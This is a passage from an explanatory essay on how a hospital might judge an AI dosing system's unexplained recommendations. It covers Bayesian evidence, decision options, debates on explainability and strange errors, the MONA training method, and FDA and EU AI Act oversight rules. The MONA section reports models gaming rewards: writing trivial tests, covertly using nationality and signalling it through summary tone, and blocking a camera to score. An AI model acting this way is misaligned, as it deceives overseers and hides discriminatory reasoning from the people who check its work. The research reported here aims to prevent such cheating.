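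If the hospital randomly assigned only the patients about whom they disagree, it would need about 900 in each group. It would have to screen some 90,000 patients to find them, probably with the help of other hospitals, and wait two years for the results. It would also need cardiologists who were unsure enough to accept either dose, and an independent committee that could stop the trial if one group did much worse. The trial would have to study one kind of disagreement at a time, such as lower doses for patients with the same pattern of kidney function, because combined results could hide a harmful recommendation among several good ones. Even then, the result would be an average for patients like the 70-year-old woman, so the half dose could help most of them and still be wrong for her.

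## Deciding what to do with an output that stays unexplained

After all these checks, the hospital may still not know whether the woman's half dose is an insight, but her cardiologists have to prescribe something. They can use the evidence to estimate the probability that it is, work out how high that probability must be for the half dose to be worth the risk, and decide what to do in the meantime.

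### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the odds that an output is an insight ($I$) after a test result ($E$):

$$\frac{P(I\mid E)}{P(\text{not } I\mid E)}=\frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)}\times\frac{P(E\mid I)}{P(E\mid \text{not } I)}$$

The last fraction compares how often insights produce that result with how often other outputs do. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose one in five of the system's unexplained recommendations has turned out to be an insight, which gives starting odds of 1 to 4. The half dose then passes the consistency checks and succeeds in a pilot, a small study of new patients.

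| Evidence so far | Insights with this result | Other outputs with this result | Odds of insight | Probability of insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Passes the consistency checks | 95% | 50% | 0.475 | 0.32 |
| Succeeds in a pilot | 80% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.66 |

Whether 0.66 is high enough depends on the stakes. Suppose the half dose gives one more unit of benefit than the usual dose if it is an insight, and three fewer if it is not. If $p$ is the probability of an insight, the expected gain is $p-3(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75. At 0.66, adopting the half dose would lose about 0.38 units per patient on average.

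The hospital should therefore consider a second pilot. If it is as accurate as the first and independent of it, it has a 59% chance of success, which would raise the probability of an insight to 0.88. Adopting the half dose would then gain an average of 0.53 units per patient. If the second pilot fails, the probability drops back to 0.32 and the hospital keeps the usual dose. The second pilot is therefore worth about 0.32 units (59% of 0.53) for each future patient, and the hospital should run it if the total gain across those patients exceeds the pilot's cost. Success in a single stricter pilot, in which 80% of insights and only 5% of other outputs succeeded, would have raised the probability to 0.88 without a second pilot.

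The starting odds matter as much as the tests. If only one unexplained recommendation in 100 were an insight, a recommendation that passed the consistency checks and the first pilot would still have only a 7% chance of being one. An auditor with no record of how earlier cases turned out should repeat the calculation with several starting odds and see whether the decision changes.

### Tests that share a weakness

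Multiplying the results together assumes that the 80% and 20% still hold among outputs that have passed the earlier tests, which is often false. Suppose both pilots recruit from the same clinic, whose patients are unusually healthy. A harmful dose that looked good there once will probably look good again. If 60% of the bad outputs that passed the first pilot also pass the second, along with 90% of the insights, a second success raises the probability only to 0.74. The hospital would think the probability was 0.88 and adopt the dose, even though 0.74 is just below its threshold.

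The problem is even worse if the pilot measures the proxy objective. In the invented example from the consistency checks, an output that passed had a 42% chance of being proxy exploitation, a 30% chance of being an error and a 28% chance of being an insight. Suppose the hospital then runs a pilot that counts returns within 30 days, and that 80% of insights, 80% of cases of proxy exploitation and 10% of errors succeed. After a success, the chance of error falls to 5% and the chance of insight rises to 38%, but proxy exploitation is still the most likely explanation, at 57%. More pilots of the same kind would never separate it from insight, because both succeed equally often.

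Before adding a test to the calculation, the auditor should ask what kind of bad output would have passed all the earlier tests, and how often that kind would also pass the new one.

### Reject, defer, test or adopt

Some recommendations break a rule that applies whatever the reason behind them, and the hospital can reject those without estimating any probability. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) applies this idea to financial advice, checking whether the advice is valid and stable across repeated runs before considering its returns. For example, if a broker charges $2.50 for every $1,000 or part of it, splitting a $900 order into two $450 orders raises the fee from $2.50 to $5 for no benefit.

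In 24 difficult scenarios, GPT-5.5 gave valid portfolio advice in 60% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 53%. Stating the rules in words hardly helped, but supplying the fee arithmetic raised these rates to 100% and 99%. Barbieri and colleagues also measured how closely the advice matched a reference portfolio, but they did not count disagreement as failure because it could be either a useful new idea or an error. A hospital can likewise reject doses that no tablet can supply, or drugs to which the patient is allergic, without rejecting everything that departs from usual practice.

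Rejection also makes sense when the usual treatment works well and a mistake would do permanent harm. It takes little effort, and the doctors can justify it. But the hospital will lose some insights without noticing, because nobody sees what the rejected dose would have done. It should at least keep a list of rejected recommendations. If the same unexplained dose keeps coming up for similar patients, and those patients do badly on the usual one, the recommendation is worth re-examining.

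Deferring is better when more evidence is coming. Mathematicians can leave a theorem out of their own work until somebody has understood its proof, and they lose little by waiting. But this woman needs a dose today, so deferring and rejecting both mean giving her 10 mg. Deferring differs from rejecting only for later patients, and only if the hospital sets a date to return to the question.

A small, reversible test is suitable when the probability is too low for adoption but high enough to investigate. The cardiologists might start with 7.5 mg, check the patients every week, and return to 10 mg if they get worse. This protects patients only from harms that appear quickly. If the lower dose causes deaths in the second year, raising it again can't reverse them. Weekly blood pressure readings may miss that risk because they are another proxy for survival.

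Adopting the dose with monitoring is reasonable once the probability exceeds the threshold. The hospital should restrict it to patients like those in the pilots and write down in advance which results would make it stop. Monitoring gives weak protection against rare harms. If the half dose causes a serious complication in one patient in 200, the hospital must monitor about 600 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and one case would not show that the dose caused the complication.

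### Whether a good track record is enough

Researchers disagree about whether doctors may use the half dose if the probability passes 0.75 but nobody can find a reason for that dose.

One side thinks good evidence that a system works is enough. In a 2021 *Science* article quoted in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's Error Statistics post *The AI/ML Wars*, Babic and colleagues call explanations generated after the fact "fool's gold" because they need not give the actual reasons for a prediction. They want regulators to put more weight on well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and less on whether anyone can explain the system. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues make a similar case by comparing AI with acetaminophen (paracetamol). Scientists still have competing explanations of how the drug works, but many randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective.

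In *The Deception of Certainty*, Funer (2022) lists Durán and Jongsma among those who think demonstrated reliability can justify using a system, a view he opposes. He also summarises an argument by Alex London, who points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades with little idea of how it worked and still don't fully understand lithium. London adds that doctors' own judgements are often opaque.

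Unlike a trial of lithium, which tests the drug itself, a trial of a dosing system mostly tests ordinary recommendations. A good average result is therefore little evidence about whether 70-year-old women should get half doses. The case for relying on a trial is much stronger if it covers the kind of recommendation in dispute.

An AI could have a much better record than an expert and still be wrong in most of the cases that reach an auditor. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) gives the example of an oncologist who thinks a patient is eligible for chemotherapy and an AI that thinks the patient is not. The oncologist is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and the AI in 990. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree in 60 cases, and the AI is right in 50 of them. But suppose the oncologist sees her mistake in 48 of those 50 when she looks again. The 12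 disagreements she still can't explain go to an auditor, and the AI is wrong in 10 of them.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs object to relying on the better record for a different reason, which is that it shows how many errors were made but not what kind. People know roughly what kinds of mistakes doctors make, so a doctor's error rate is usually informative enough. AI systems also make what Rathkopf and Heinrichs call *strange errors*. These result from details of the input that people miss or consider irrelevant, and they would look wildly wrong to anyone who knew the truth. For example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, but a network classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. A medical system might similarly diagnose meningitis in someone with a brain tumour.

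To give worse errors more weight, the hospital would have to know how bad the errors can get, and testing gives only limited assurance. After 10,000 cases without a strange error, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider a rule, adapted from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, that would allow only systems whose answers are always within a fixed distance of the truth. They point out that nobody can test every possible input, so nobody can be sure that a system meets the limit. They add that the rule could exclude accurate systems that occasionally make strange errors in favour of less accurate ones whose errors are ordinary but might harm more patients. The rule is also hard to apply to unexplained outputs, because nobody knows the right answer from which to measure the distance. If the hospital measured from the experts' usual answer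 instead, it would exclude insights as well as strange errors. It can limit the damage more easily by refusing any dose outside a range that doctors already consider survivable.

Strange errors also make it harder to decide who is to blame. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that engineers and doctors can't be culpable for failing to foresee a particular strange error, but they can be culpable for ignoring the fact that such errors happen or hiding it from patients. They therefore recommend compensation schemes that don't depend on finding someone at fault.

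Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would avoid opaque systems altogether in high-stakes decisions. According to Error Statistics, she proposes banning them wherever a readable model performs equally well, and she thinks such a model is usually available. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia results support her view, since their readable model was about as accurate as less readable methods and revealed the asthma problem.

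Mayo doubts that readability would make a model reliable. She describes a Duke University model for choosing chemotherapy that probably wasn't a black box, but doctors were using it before anyone had properly validated it. A commenter on her post adds that easily read rules can change when researchers refit them to new data, which makes them a poor justification for a decision. Rudin's rule also compares average performance. A readable model could perform as well as the hospital's system across all patients but recommend the full dose for this woman, and the hospital would still not know which dose was right for her.

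Funer objects that a doctor's authority to give advice depends on being able to give reasons for it if the patient asks. The patient may not follow every detail but can judge whether the reasons are consistent and fit the evidence. An opaque system provides no reasons for either of them to question. A doctor who disagrees with the system can recheck her own reasoning, and may well find a mistake, but she can't check the system's. Funer also argues that many medical decisions depend on values as well as physiology. The system's output may reflect a trade-off between longer life and quality of life that the patient would reject, without anyone knowing.

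Funer accepts that accuracy is enough for some decisions, such as taking an aspirin. He may overestimate how much patients learn by questioning doctors, though, since people also rationalise. A doctor can also give a good reason for a treatment without knowing how it works. If a trial had covered this kind of dose, the doctor could tell the woman that fewer patients like her died on the lower dose, though nobody knows why, and that this dose may cause more swelling in her legs. The woman could then weigh survival against discomfort. Without such a trial, the doctor could say only that the system is usually right, which is a poor answer to a patient asking about an unusual recommendation.

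### Training a system to avoid steps nobody understands

Developers can train a system in a way that reduces its incentive to produce baffling outputs, instead of judging those outputs one at a time. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this for multi-step strategies, called *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system in situation $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises the immediate reward plus all the rewards it can expect later:

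$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. An odd early step can therefore earn credit for a high score many steps later, whether or not anyone understands the connection. MONA removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

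Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The system can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to help. It gets no training reward for the later results of a trick it sets up now. If the hospital's system drafted the notes that staff use to classify return visits, training would reward misleading wording only to the extent that a doctor approved of the notes.

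Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings:

- **Writing tests, then code.** Under ordinary training, the language model learned to write trivial tests. Under MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
- **Summarising loan applications, then deciding.** The sign of an applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality matched it every time. The ordinary model secretly used nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without it, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.
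- **Pushing a box into a hole.** On a small grid, a system earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. If one box took 6 steps, an honest system would earn 0.94. If blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes took 15, that would earn 1.85. Ordinary training learned to block the camera, and MONA did not.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports DeepMind's released results for a neural-network version of the box game. The ordinary system cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA system never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. *MONA Three Month Later*, an update from the original team, adds that MONA also removed the cheating from a system that had already learned it. The team had also tried an auction with several agents, but the results were inconclusive.

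The approval must not depend on the outcome. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval. The system learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned. Even a prediction market could cause this problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score without mentioning it.

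Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA loses good strategies that nobody understands, and say move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to reach with it. A system trained this way could still outperform people, because judging a good step is easier than thinking of one, but it would produce fewer insights. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and fix.

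MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step. Recommending one dose at discharge is a single step, so if the hospital keeps rewarding 30-day results, the recommendation for the woman would be as doubtful as before. The hospital would have to change the reward itself, for instance by basing it on the cardiologists' approval, and the system would then probably learn to recommend the usual dose.

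Using people's approval also requires them to judge well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that tired overseers may approve plans quickly if the reasons sound fluent, and that training on their approval can reinforce the conditions that weakened their judgement. Replacing people with a model of their approval has not worked well so far. In Heath's tests on the box game, the best system trained on learned approval never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It may have avoided cheating only because it had barely learned to do anything. Heath trained his systems for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. His results show that learned approval is hard to get right, but they don't show whether the cheating would return with more training.

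MONA is therefore most attractive where a disguised failure would be disastrous and a missed insight merely disappointing.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on 13 December 2016, excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To be excluded, software must meet four conditions, one of which is that it is intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding how to treat a patient. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that doesn't meet all four conditions can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a device.

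The current FDA guidance, which is not binding, dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. The law firm Frier Levitt lists what the agency recommends disclosing to meet the review condition, including the intended patients, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A cardiologist could read all of this and still not know why the system halved this woman's dose. If a system's recommendations regularly baffle specialists, its developer would probably struggle to argue that specialists can independently review the basis for them.

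Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the 2026 guidance more explicitly permits software to give a single recommendation instead of a list of options. But National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. A doctor with two minutes to act may not have time to review the software's reasons, even when it provides them.

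Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, and override it or stop the system. This protects a cardiologist's power to refuse the half dose, but it doesn't give her a good way to decide whether she should.

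These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which would probably include the hospital's dosing system.

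Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision relies on a high-risk stand-alone system and significantly affects them. They can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A borrower could use this right if a bank refused them after an AI credit check. The woman probably could not, because the article does not cover AI that is high-risk only as part of a regulated product. The article also doesn't require the bank to show that its explanation is faithful, so the borrower could find it hard to challenge a plausible rationalisation.
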